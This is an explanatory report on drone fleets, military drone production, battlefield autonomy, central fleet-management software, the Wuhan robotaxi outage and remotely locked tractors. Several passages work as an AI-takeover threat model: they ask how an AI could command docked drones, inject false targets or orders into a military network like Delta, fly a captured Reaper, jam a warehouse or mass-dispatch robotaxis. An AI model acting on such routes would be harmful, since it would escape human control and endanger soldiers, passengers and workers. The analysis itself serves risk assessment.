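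The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also estimates how many drones are active. Its July 2026 compendium lists 424,516 commercial drones, about 1.55 million recreational ones, 885,000 under 250 grams and 8,637 over 55 pounds (25 kg), or about 2.9 million in all. The recreational figure may be too high, because the FAA says it multiplied about 323,000 registered owners by an average of three drones each, which gives just under a million. Using that result would lower the total to about 2.3 million.

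The FAA estimates how many of the smallest drones are in use by multiplying yearly imports by an average life of about three years, though many last only weeks or months. This method works only when imports are steady, but American imports of these drones fell from 310,000 in 2024 to 9,500 in 2025. The FAA expects the fleet to settle at about 600,000 by 2028, which would require imports to recover to about 200,000 a year.

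Registers also include drones that can no longer fly. A commercial registration in the United States lasts three years, so a drone that crashes in its first month can stay registered for almost three more years unless its owner cancels the registration.

The number of drones registered in China grew by 51 per cent in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Drone flights in China rose nearly 70% in 2025 over 2024*. At that rate it would double in 20 months, but some of the growth may come from stricter enforcement. Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025) reports that from May 2026 buyers must register a new drone before they can activate it, so registrations will probably rise faster than the actual number of drones.

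China Daily's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-2025* gives the industry ministry's higher count alongside the number of companies and product types registered. The count may therefore include drones that makers have registered but owners haven't.

Most of these drones spend little time in the air. China's aviation regulator recorded 45.3 million flight hours in 2025, or about 14 hours per registered drone. On average, about 5,200 were flying at any moment.

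Europe's figure, from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, counts operators rather than drones. Owners must generally register if their drone has a camera, weighs at least 250 grams or could hit someone with more than 80 joules of energy, according to EASA's *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*. If each operator had 1.8 drones, the average for American hobbyists who fly drones but not model aircraft, Europe would have about 3.6 million drones.

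The world total is more uncertain. China's Guangdong province made 6.94 million civilian drones in 2024, according to *Service platform launched for low-altitude flights* (2025). If they last three years, production at that rate would sustain a fleet of about 21 million. Drones made elsewhere would add to this, but the fleet may be smaller if many of Guangdong's drones are toys that break quickly.

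DJI, based in Guangdong, probably has about 70 per cent of world sales. Market analysts have often given similar figures, and two other estimates are consistent with this share. The FAA puts China's share of the global commercial market at roughly 90 per cent, and Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) puts DJI's share of the American market at over half.

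### Spraying drones on farms

DJI Agriculture (2026) reports that over 600,000 of its farm drones were in use in more than 100 countries and regions at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier (DJI, 2025). At that rate, the fleet doubles roughly every 20 months. These are DJI's own figures, and they may include drones farmers no longer use. They also exclude drones made by competitors such as XAG.

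Chinese officials put the number of farm drones in China at about 250,000 in 2024. These drones treated more than 173 million hectares that year, according to a white paper by DJI and the newspaper Farmers' Daily, cited in FreshPlaza's *China reports global growth in agricultural drone use*. That is more than all of China's cropland, so the figure must include repeat treatments of the same fields. The total works out to about 700 hectares per drone.

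A typical spraying job goes like this:

1. The operator maps the field, by walking round its edge with the controller or marking it on an aerial image, and adds obstacles such as trees and power lines.
2. The operator chooses the dose, height and speed. Software then draws parallel lines across the field for the drone to follow.
3. A worker mixes pesticide with water, fills the tank and fits a charged battery.
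4. The drone takes off and flies the lines by satellite positioning. Radar keeps it at a steady height above the crop, and the pump slows down when the drone does, so that the dose stays even.
5. When the tank or battery runs low, the drone stores its position and flies back. The worker refills the tank and swaps the battery, and the drone continues from where it stopped.
6. At the end, the worker rinses the tank and hoses.

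DJI's Agras T50, a common model, holds 40 litres of spray. At 15 litres per hectare, a full tank covers 2.7 hectares. Spraying that area takes about eight minutes if the drone flies at 7 metres per second along lines 8 metres apart. With two minutes between flights to refill the tank and change the battery, the drone could make 48 flights in an eight-hour day and treat almost 130 hectares. A worker would have to mix more than 1,900 litres of spray and swap a 12 kg battery 48 times.

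Wind and travel between fields keep most drones below that pace. Even so, 700 hectares a year is only five or six days of work at that pace. Much of the fleet's capacity goes unused, though farmers in a given region tend to need their drones in the same few weeks.

An AI could plan the route and start the flight, and the drone already flies itself. Mixing, refilling and battery swaps are harder to automate because they happen at the edge of a different field every day. According to the white paper, farm drones provide work for nearly 500,000 people in China, about two per drone.

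In the United States, new registrations of large spraying drones fell from 1,432 in 2024 to 592 in 2025, according to the FAA. Registrations of other large drones tripled to 4,161. European farmers have hardly used spraying drones because the EU bans most aerial spraying, but DroneXL (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to ease the ban.

### Delivery drones

The American company Zipline began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 and passed two million drone deliveries in early 2026. Wing, a sister company of Google, had made about 750,000 by then. The Chinese company Meituan, which delivers restaurant meals, had made several hundred thousand.

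Seetao, a Chinese trade site, cites a projection of more than 2 million drone delivery flights in China in 2025. Even if it is correct, China's parcel companies deliver that many parcels about every six minutes. Some cities have built a lot of drone infrastructure. Shenzhen, for example, had 310 drone logistics routes and more than 1,200 drone takeoff and landing sites in February 2026, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

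Delivery companies publish little about the size of their drone fleets, but they don't need many aircraft. If each drone makes ten flights a day, about 550 could make 2 million deliveries a year. Zipline, Wing, Meituan and smaller companies such as Manna and Flytrex together probably have, at most, a few thousand drones in regular service.

One remote pilot can supervise many of these drones because they fly themselves and the pilot mainly watches for problems. Regulators have let a single Wing pilot oversee dozens at once. Most of the human work is on the ground. Shop staff pack each order and attach it to the drone or put it in a loading device, and technicians inspect and repair the aircraft. Wing's drone hovers over the customer's garden and lowers the package on a line, so nobody has to meet the drone.

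### Payload, flight time and range

| | Camera drone (DJI Mavic 3) | Spraying drone (DJI Agras T50) | Delivery drone (Wing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 0.9 kg | 92 kg with a full tank | about 6 kg |
| Payload | None besides its camera | 40 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Flight time | Up to 46 minutes | 7 minutes full, 18 empty | Over 10 minutes |
| Distance | Up to 30 km in total | Within 2 km of the operator | About 10 km each way |

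These are the makers' approximate figures, mostly for calm weather. DJI doesn't design camera drones like the Mavic to carry anything, but soldiers have adapted them to drop grenades. In ordinary commercial use, flights average 24 minutes, according to the FAA's survey.

The spraying drone's short flight time follows from the physics of hovering. For a drone with a given set of rotors, the power needed to hover rises with total mass m to the power of 1.5. With battery energy E, the flight time is therefore

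t ∝ E / m^1.5

A full T50 weighs 92 kg and an empty one 52 kg. The formula predicts that the empty drone will hover 2.35 times as long, or about 16 minutes instead of seven. DJI's figure of 18 minutes is close to that. Wing's drone needs much less power to stay up on the way to the customer because it is held up by wings instead of rotors.

Larger models can lift more, and farmers in hilly parts of China use some to carry fruit down from orchards. But even a very large fleet can't lift much by industrial standards. If 600,000 spraying drones each took off with 40 kg, they would lift 24,000 tonnes, less than a single Rio Tinto ore train carries.

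### What limits central command

Light shows in China have used one computer to fly more than 10,000 drones at once, each following its own path. A crew has to charge the drones and set them out beforehand, and all of them are within range of the same radio system.

An AI in a data centre could reach most privately owned drones only through their handsets. A handset's radio link can reach 10 km or more in open country, but buildings and hills can cut it to a kilometre or two.

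Delivery drones and docked drones are easier to command remotely. A dock is a weatherproof box, usually with an internet connection, that opens to launch a drone and recharges it after it lands. Police forces and power companies use docked drones for surveillance and inspections. These drones can work for days without anyone beside them, so they meet all four conditions for a machine that an AI could direct. Most carry only cameras and other sensors, however.

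Geofencing software keeps drones out of places such as airports, but a drone's maker can loosen these limits. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of its American no-fly zones with warnings.

Drones with remote identification broadcast their identity and position by radio. The police can use this to find the operator, but not to control the drone. Some governments want to make remote identification a condition of flying. Sixth Tone reports that new Chinese standards require a drone to block its own take-off if user identification fails. DroneXL (2026) describes an EU proposal that would prevent drones with remote identification from taking off until someone has entered an operator's registration number.

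Aviation law also restricts flights that are already technically possible. The FAA's rules for commercial drones require the pilot or a team of observers to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight. Most operators need an individual waiver to fly farther, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, called Part 108, in August 2025. The law required a final version by 7 December 2026, but the rule was still under White House review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Much of the dispute is over right of way. The proposal would often require pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones. Industry officials in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the coming rule a starting point for flying at commercial scale.

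### American restrictions on Chinese drones

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves radio equipment, so it can keep a new drone off the market. In December 2025 it stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. Its fact sheet, FCC (2025), says people could keep using models it had already authorised, and shops could keep selling them. The commission later exempted some drones and parts made outside China, and in July 2026 it said it would extend those exemptions until January 2028. DJI is challenging the import ban in court.

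Two proposals from July 2026 would go further. One would stop the import and marketing of drones from nine companies, including XAG, that the commission had already authorised. Owners could still fly them (*Rupprecht Law*, sUAS News, 2026).

The other would ban imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones, including those that can fly in swarms, according to *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that the definition also includes lidar, thermal cameras and aerosol systems, even on approved models. Aerosol systems could well include the nozzles on spraying drones. TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'* reports that 98.6 per cent of those who responded to the proposal opposed it. On 1 December, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm,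 2026) still described the ban as proposed.

DJI is also on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. The Defense Department can't sign contracts with companies on the list, and from 2027 it also won't be allowed to buy their products through third parties. In August 2026 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider DJI's place on the list, as Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*.

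American drone imports fell from about 470,000 in 2024 to 56,000 in 2025, before most of these measures. American companies are expanding production, but the FAA says most still depend on Chinese suppliers for essential parts such as batteries, motors and flight controllers.

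## Military drones and ground robots

Ukraine and Russia will probably make between 13 and 16 million small attack drones in 2026, nearly as many as there are civilian drones in the world. But most of the attack drones explode on their first mission, often within weeks of leaving the factory, so the two armies may have only 0.5 to 2.5 million at any moment. Nearly every one needs its own pilot.

### Production in four countries

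A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching its camera feed. Most armed FPVs fly into their target and explode. FPVs account for most of the drones Ukraine and Russia make, but some official figures cover drones of every kind.

| Country | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | over 1.5 million FPVs bought | 4.5 million FPVs in purchase plans | 6 to 9 million FPVs made |
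| Russia | over 1.5 million drones of all kinds made | about 4 million FPVs made | over 7 million FPVs planned |
| United States | no total | about 50,000 drones a year bought by the army | under 200,000 drones in one programme's orders |
| China | no total | no total | no total |

Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and nearly everyone who gives one has a stake in it. In July 2026, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the country was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). He needs allies to believe that Ukrainian factories can put allied money to use.

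РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* cites Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who expects Ukraine to produce 8 to 9 million FPVs in 2026, not counting bombers, winged drones or interceptors. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that the forecast in July was only 6 to 7 million. Production may have sped up since then, or Firsov may be too optimistic.

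The Russian figure for 2024 comes from Vladimir Putin, who had good reason to make it sound large. The later figures come from Ukraine. Its General Staff says Russia plans to make over 7 million FPVs in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, and РБК-Україна cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 7.3 million. Ukraine gets more help when Russia looks stronger, but it also has a strong reason to count Russian drones correctly.

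EU defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius says Russia plans to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027 (Билык, 2026, *20 миллионов дронов*). That would be nearly three times the FPV drone output planned for 2026. Kubilius gave the figure while the EU was preparing funding for Ukrainian weapons, so it is best read as a warning.

The American army secretary, Dan Driscoll, gave the figure of 50,000 in late 2025 while arguing for at least a million drones over the next two to three years. The figure for 2026 covers the Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme and runs to February 2027. These numbers are fairly believable because governments rarely like to admit that they are behind, though a low count also helps to win money from Congress.

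China doesn't publish its military drone production. Press reports in late 2024 described an order for almost a million small attack drones, without official confirmation. China could certainly make many more, given the size of its civilian drone industry.

Based on the table, Russian FPV output is doubling about every 15 months. Ukraine's has probably doubled faster, in under a year, but that estimate is rough because it compares 2024 purchases with 2026 production.

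### Capacity, orders, deliveries and use

News reports can use "production" to mean any of four numbers. Capacity is what factories could make with enough money and parts, orders are what an army has contracted for, deliveries are what it has received, and use is what it has launched.

On 11 October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold. The headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) misstates the second figure, because 3.7-fold growth is a rise of 270 per cent and deliveries to one agency aren't national production. The Ukrainian news site h.ua reports that the 3.7-fold rise covers only FPVs. If national FPV output had grown that much from the 4.5 million planned for 2025, it would now be nearly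 17 million, about twice Firsov's estimate.

The order figures are also hard to reconcile. According to h.ua, the agency's FPV orders in 2026 were already 54 per cent above the total for 2025, while its orders for all drones were 300 per cent above. FPVs are the most common type, so either orders for other drones have grown much faster or the two percentages measure different things, such as the number of drones and their value. The agency ordered drones worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $7.5 billion) in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026).

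Sources also confuse the number of drones launched with the number produced. In August, Zelensky said Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day and should launch 1,000 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to launch 1,000 drones at Russia daily*). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) gives 300 as the number produced each day. In November, Ukraine was planning to double its drone supplies and triple its deep strikes (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*). Tripling 300 daily launches would bring Ukraine close to Zelensky's goal. Washington had asked Ukraine to put front-line defence first.

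Production plans are an unreliable guide to what an army has. In January 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). By October, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 10,000 long-range drones a month, or 330 a day, including unarmed decoys.

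### Why a year's production is not a stock

An army that uses its drones quickly never has a year's output in store. If production and use are steady,

inventory = production rate × average time before use

There seem to be no published figures for the time between an FPV drone leaving the factory and making its last flight. The example below assumes two weeks in the low case and eight weeks in the high case.

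| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV output per year | 6 million | 9 million |
| Russian FPV output per year | 7 million | 7.3 million |
| Average time before use | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Ukrainian inventory | 230,000 | 1.4 million |
| Russian inventory | 270,000 | 1.1 million |
| Both | 500,000 | 2.5 million |

Almost all of the gap between the two totals comes from the waiting time. A ceasefire would make it much longer, and at current production the two armies could then have more than 10 million FPV drones within a year.

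Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that in October 2026 Russia was making about 4,000 jet-powered long-range strike drones and 2,000 slower Geran-2s a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Russia had about 6,200 strike drones of all versions in reserve, equal to about one month's output.

Other Ukrainian sources give different figures. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*, which relies on unnamed people in Ukraine's forces, reports that Russia makes only 2,000 jet drones a month but has about 10,000 drones in reserve, counting only the slower ones. Another UNITED24 Media article, *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, gives a middle figure of 3,000 jet drones a month.

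Launch numbers help to choose between these estimates. Zelensky said Russia launched more than 2,730 jet drones in September, according to Advance.hr's *Ruski plan za novu generaciju udarnih dronova* (2026). If Russia made only 2,000 that month, its stock was shrinking. But CBS News' *Russia is stockpiling weapons to intensify attacks on Ukraine, analysts say* describes a growing stock of jet drones at the end of September, which fits an output of 3,000 or 4,000 better, although Russia could have built up most of that stock earlier in the year.

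Leaked documents from the Russian state company Rosatom suggest lower output. They describe a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 per cent by 2029 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*). These figures imply that output started at about 36,000 a year, half of what Ukrainian intelligence now reports. The documents may predate the recent expansion.

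### Five classes of machine and who controls them

| Class | Main job | Who controls it | Used again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drone | Hitting soldiers and vehicles near the front | One pilot per drone, by radio or optical cable | Rarely |
| Long-range strike drone | Hitting targets hundreds of kilometres away | A crew sets the route before launch, and some can be steered on the way | No |
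| Large aircraft | Watching an area for many hours, and sometimes firing missiles | A crew in a ground station, often by satellite | Yes |
| Sea drone | Attacking ships and harbours | A remote operator, usually by satellite | Sometimes |
| Ground robot | Carrying supplies and wounded soldiers | A remote operator, mostly by radio | Yes |

FPVs have changed how armies fight because they are so numerous. Firsov says that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war but now have two to four, because drones can catch almost anyone who moves. Many FPVs now trail a thin optical cable, which jammers can't block. Only the pilot at the other end of the cable can send the drone commands.

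Long-range drones are more like slow cruise missiles. Russia's newer jet versions fly at 400 to 500 km/h, and Ukraine stops about 55 to 60 per cent of them, compared with more than 90 per cent of the slower ones. Russia still gets most of the engines from China, according to UNITED24 Media, so it may struggle to make many more. Russia's monthly total of 10,000 also includes plywood and foam decoys, which are built only to draw fire and would be of little other use to anyone who took control of them.

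Large drones are far fewer, probably a few thousand worldwide, but each can do much more. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and stay up for more than 24 hours. A pilot and a sensor operator control it, and other crews take over during the mission. In 2025, the US Air Force began flying prototypes of two uncrewed fighters, which are expected to fly themselves while following instructions from a pilot in another aircraft.

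Ukraine's sea drones are small, fast boats, most of them packed with explosives. They sank several Russian warships in early 2024, and by Ukraine's account a version armed with missiles shot down two Russian fighter jets in May 2025. There seems to be no public count of them. Sea drones are larger and more expensive than FPV drones and have fewer targets, so there are probably hundreds or low thousands of them.

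A typical ground robot is a low platform on wheels or tracks that takes ammunition, food and water to positions that trucks can't reach safely. Syrskyi, who commands Ukraine's army, said in June 2026 that such robots handled a significant part of front-line logistics, according to Радіо Свобода's *Сирський оцінив перевагу Сил оборони над Росією за напрямком FPV-дронів*. He is well placed to know, but "significant" could mean a tenth or a half. Ukraine had planned to supply 15,000 ground robots in 2025.

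Unlike an exploding drone, a ground robot can deliver its load and come back for another. But soldiers load and unload it, an operator steers it through mud and craters, and many robots last no more than a few trips.

### How much the machines do by themselves

Most drones in the war have some automatic functions, but few choose their own targets. Four kinds of autonomy are in use, some far more common than others.

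Navigation without satellite signals is probably the most widespread form of autonomy, at least on long-range drones. Both sides jam satellite positioning, so a drone may compare what its camera sees with stored images of the ground. This only guides the drone to a place that people chose before launch. Most first-person-view (FPV) drones don't need it because the pilot navigates by the camera picture.

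With last-stage guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone toward it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that this kind of autonomy could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

Known orders for targeting systems are still small compared with total drone production. Germany is paying for 50,000 FPVs with targeting software from the American firm Auterion, according to *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026). That is about 0.6 per cent of the FPVs Firsov expects Ukraine to make in 2026. In 2025 the Pentagon also paid for 33,000 of Auterion's guidance kits for Ukraine. Several Ukrainian firms sell similar systems, so the true share is higher, perhaps several per cent. Armies would surely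 have put the software on many more drones by now if it worked as well everywhere as Bondar's numbers suggest. Price, poor cameras and bad weather may all be limiting its use.

Target recognition software picks out objects such as tanks and soldiers in video. So far, it seems to be used mainly to help people watch more video than they otherwise could. In 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said that one of its systems was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Some drones can also attack the targets they recognise without a person's approval, but there is little evidence of regular use.

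Coordinated groups of drones are the rarest. Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 missions by September 2025, mostly with three drones at a time. After people picked the target area, the drones decided among themselves when each would strike. The company said a mission needed three people instead of nine. Powers mentions a deal that gives British firms Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, which suggests that larger groups were still under development in late 2026. Russia's strike drones often arrive in twos and threes, but drones launched together don't necessarily coordinate their decisions.

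### What a central network could command

Ukraine's best-known military network, Delta, combines drone video and soldiers' reports on a shared digital map. A commander can watch several live feeds and choose a target within minutes. The order then goes to a drone crew, whose pilot controls the drone through a separate link. American firms sell software that can send tasks directly to drones from several makers, but the first-person-view (FPV) drones that make up most of the world's military drones generally aren't connected to such software.

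An AI that got into a network like Delta could therefore see a great deal but move very little by itself. It might still add false targets or write convincing orders, and soldiers would then do the physical work without knowing who had asked for it.

People also have to bring the drone to the front, charge its batteries, fit the explosive, choose a launch site and put the drone in place long before the pilot takes over. Long-range drones need their own bases. UNITED24 Media reported that Russia added shelters and launch equipment at its Tsymbulova base over four weeks in September 2026.

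Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 shows that people can be far away when drones launch. Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorries carried near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and pilots elsewhere controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. For a few hours, the drones came close to meeting the four conditions for a machine that an AI could direct. But people had spent about 18 months planning the operation, smuggling the parts, assembling the cabins and hiring drivers.

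Large aircraft and some sea drones are easier to reach from far away because their commands already travel by satellite. But military links are encrypted, and ground crews have to refuel and arm each machine before every mission. An AI that took over a Reaper in flight could control it for at most a day or so.

### Where states stand on human control

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. More than 120 states support negotiating one, as do the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in 2023 called for a treaty by 2026. Many of these states want to ban weapons that people can't adequately understand or control, and to restrict the rest.

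The countries with the most advanced weapons are more reluctant than most to agree to rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to five, with the United States and Russia among those against. Separate talks in Geneva were due to produce the elements of an agreement by a review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a binding text.

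The main disagreement is over what human control has to involve. The Pentagon's directive of January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Russia argues that existing law is enough. China has said it supports a ban, but its definition of the banned weapons would cover almost nothing in use, partly because it includes only weapons that can't be stopped once started. There is more agreement on nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use them.

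Last-stage guidance is hard to classify under these positions. A person chooses the target, so most governments would say a human made the decision. But after the radio link drops, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian walks into view. Battlefield jamming gives both armies a strong reason to buy more drones that can finish an attack without a link.

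## Central software that commands whole fleets

Many civilian machines get their orders from a fleet-management platform, central software that manages large numbers of them, whereas most military drones have their own pilots. Each machine reports its position, battery level and faults to the platform, often every few seconds. The platform assigns it jobs, updates its maps and software, and can usually stop it. An AI that controlled the platform could command the machines without breaking into each one, but it could give only the orders that their own software accepts.

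### From advice to direct control

Advice is the weakest command because a person can ignore it. A scheduling command gives a machine a job or a destination, and the machine plans its own movements. A stop command halts the machine, and direct control steers it from moment to moment.

Software updates are hard to place in this ranking. An update doesn't move any machine when it arrives, but it may let the platform do new things, within the limits of the machine's actuators.

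| Platform | What it normally sends | Strongest command |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warehouse software | Jobs for wheeled robots | Move, almost step by step |
| A robotaxi operator's cloud | Trips, map changes, answers to the car's questions | Schedule or stop (at some companies, staff can also steer remotely) |
| A carmaker's update server | New software | Update |
| John Deere's Operations Center | Field plans for the screen in the cab | Start or stop, for the few driverless tractors |
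| DJI's servers | Software and flight limits | Update, or direct control of docked drones |

Carmakers' servers connect to by far the most machines, but they can't start a journey in most cars. A robotaxi operator can send its whole fleet across a city within minutes, but even the largest has only a few thousand cars. Amazon is unusual in having both a very large fleet and detailed control over it.

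### How Amazon directs its robots

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics division, describes a warehouse floor as a network of points with permitted moves between them. A central coordinator tells a robot to pick up a shelf unit or package at one point and unload it at another. The robot can go forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Hundreds of robots share the same lanes, so one delay can spread across the floor or cause a deadlock.

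The paper's AI models forecast this traffic by using the robots' recent positions, directions, goals and loads to predict what they will do next. Each prediction is then used to make the following one, much as a language model continues a text word by word (Logistics Matters, *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*).

Amazon tested four designs on a week of data from seven floors that it had kept out of the training data. Each model forecast 60 seconds of movement. One test was how well it predicted congestion, which the paper measures as

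share of time lost = (actual travel time − travel time with no other robots in the way) / actual travel time

If a trip takes 60 seconds but would take 45 on an empty floor, the robot loses a quarter of its time to traffic.

| What the model looks at | Parameters | Average position error | Error in predicted time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot and its surroundings | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
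| Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| The floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| The floor as a network of points | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14% |

The first model did best on both measures. Its input covered only the nearest 30 robots, 100 floor markers and 100 objects, which suggests that what a robot does in the next minute depends mostly on what is nearby. The comparison is rough because the models differed in size and training data. The first model was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data, which a million robots running continuously would produce in five hours.

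Amazon said in mid-2025 that DeepFleet "will coordinate" its robots' movements and cut their travel time by 10 per cent. But the DeepFleet paper, published soon afterwards, lists routing and rescheduling as intended uses and states that the company eventually hopes to use the models beyond simulation. The 10 per cent figure is therefore better read as an expectation than as a measured result across the fleet.

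An AI that controlled the coordinating software could block every lane in a warehouse, but it could only make the robots perform the few actions they are capable of.

### The Wuhan outage

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

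One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. Videos showed that other drivers had hit some of the stopped cars from behind, though police reported no injuries.

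The official account is short:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Statement or action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Wuhan police | Gave a suspected "system failure" as the initial finding and said the investigation was continuing |
| 1 April | Apollo Go customer service | Confirmed that it had suspended service across Wuhan |
| 2 April | City transport bureau | Said it was investigating the root cause and would publish the findings |
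| May | Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li | Mentioned "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" |
| August | Apollo Go | Resumed service in parts of Wuhan |

Customer service had given other answers at first. One representative claimed not to know about a widespread fault, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, and customer service told Wang that service had resumed. Li's remark comes from Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026) of an earnings call. His prepared speech didn't mention Wuhan.

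FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported in early September that Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The city doesn't seem to have published any findings either. In August, though, the company added network failures, hacking and power failures to the known risks that passengers accept when they book a ride.

### Was it a cloud fault?

Many reports attribute the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, but no official source has confirmed this. Some, including Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), present it as fact, while others cite experts. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a driving software failure because so many cars stopped together. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested either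 a communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms.

The best evidence for a connection fault is the message in Lu's car. FintecDaily also reported that a customer service worker told another passenger the network had failed. But "network" could mean the mobile network, Baidu's servers or something else, and an automated message may not reflect a diagnosis.

The number of cars that stopped is also hard to interpret. Baidu had more than 1,000 in Wuhan, so one might expect a complete loss of the central connection to stop far more than 100. But the officer's figure was only a minimum, and many cars may have been parked or charging. A faulty update that had reached only some cars could also explain the number.

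Whatever its cause, the Wuhan outage shows that one fault can halt many machines at once. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) calls this correlated failure and contrasts it with the separate mistakes of human drivers. Something similar happened during the San Francisco blackout, when too many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at the same time.

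The Wuhan outage is not evidence that one command could redirect all those cars. A car may stop because an expected signal is missing, so halting a fleet may not require a valid command, but sending it somewhere does. The operator's dispatch system can already send such commands, and an AI with access to it could probably gather hundreds of cars in one place, though the outage did not test this.

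### New rules after Wuhan

China's forthcoming safety standard for automated driving would limit cars' dependence on a central connection. According to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), officials finished the final draft on 16 June. It allows remote assistance but doesn't let a car rely on it for driving, and the car must bring itself to a safe stop if the connection fails. The industry ministry had published an earlier draft in February, before the Wuhan outage, so the outage can't have been the original reason for the standard.

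A draft road safety law followed on 25 August. It would penalise the manufacturer or importer for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is driving, unless the company proves that the system wasn't responsible. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) says the outage prompted the law, but that summary is AI-generated, and a 2021 draft of the same law already contained rules for automated cars. The outage may still have influenced the details or the timing.

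Regulators also began to ease the halt on new permits that followed the outage. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reports that by late July the self-driving company Momenta had a new test-only licence in Shenzhen. Each city had to make its own safety assessment before allowing more.

### Tractors, buses and robots

The clearest public case of someone deliberately disabling machines remotely comes from the war in Ukraine. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. In May, CNN reported that the machines wouldn't start when they arrived because someone had locked them from a distance. Their location data also showed where they had been taken.

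CNN's account relied on an unnamed contact, so outsiders can't check every detail. The contact said the people holding the machines were looking for help to bypass the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts. The lock therefore kept them from using the machines, at least for a time, but it didn't let the owner recover or operate the machines.

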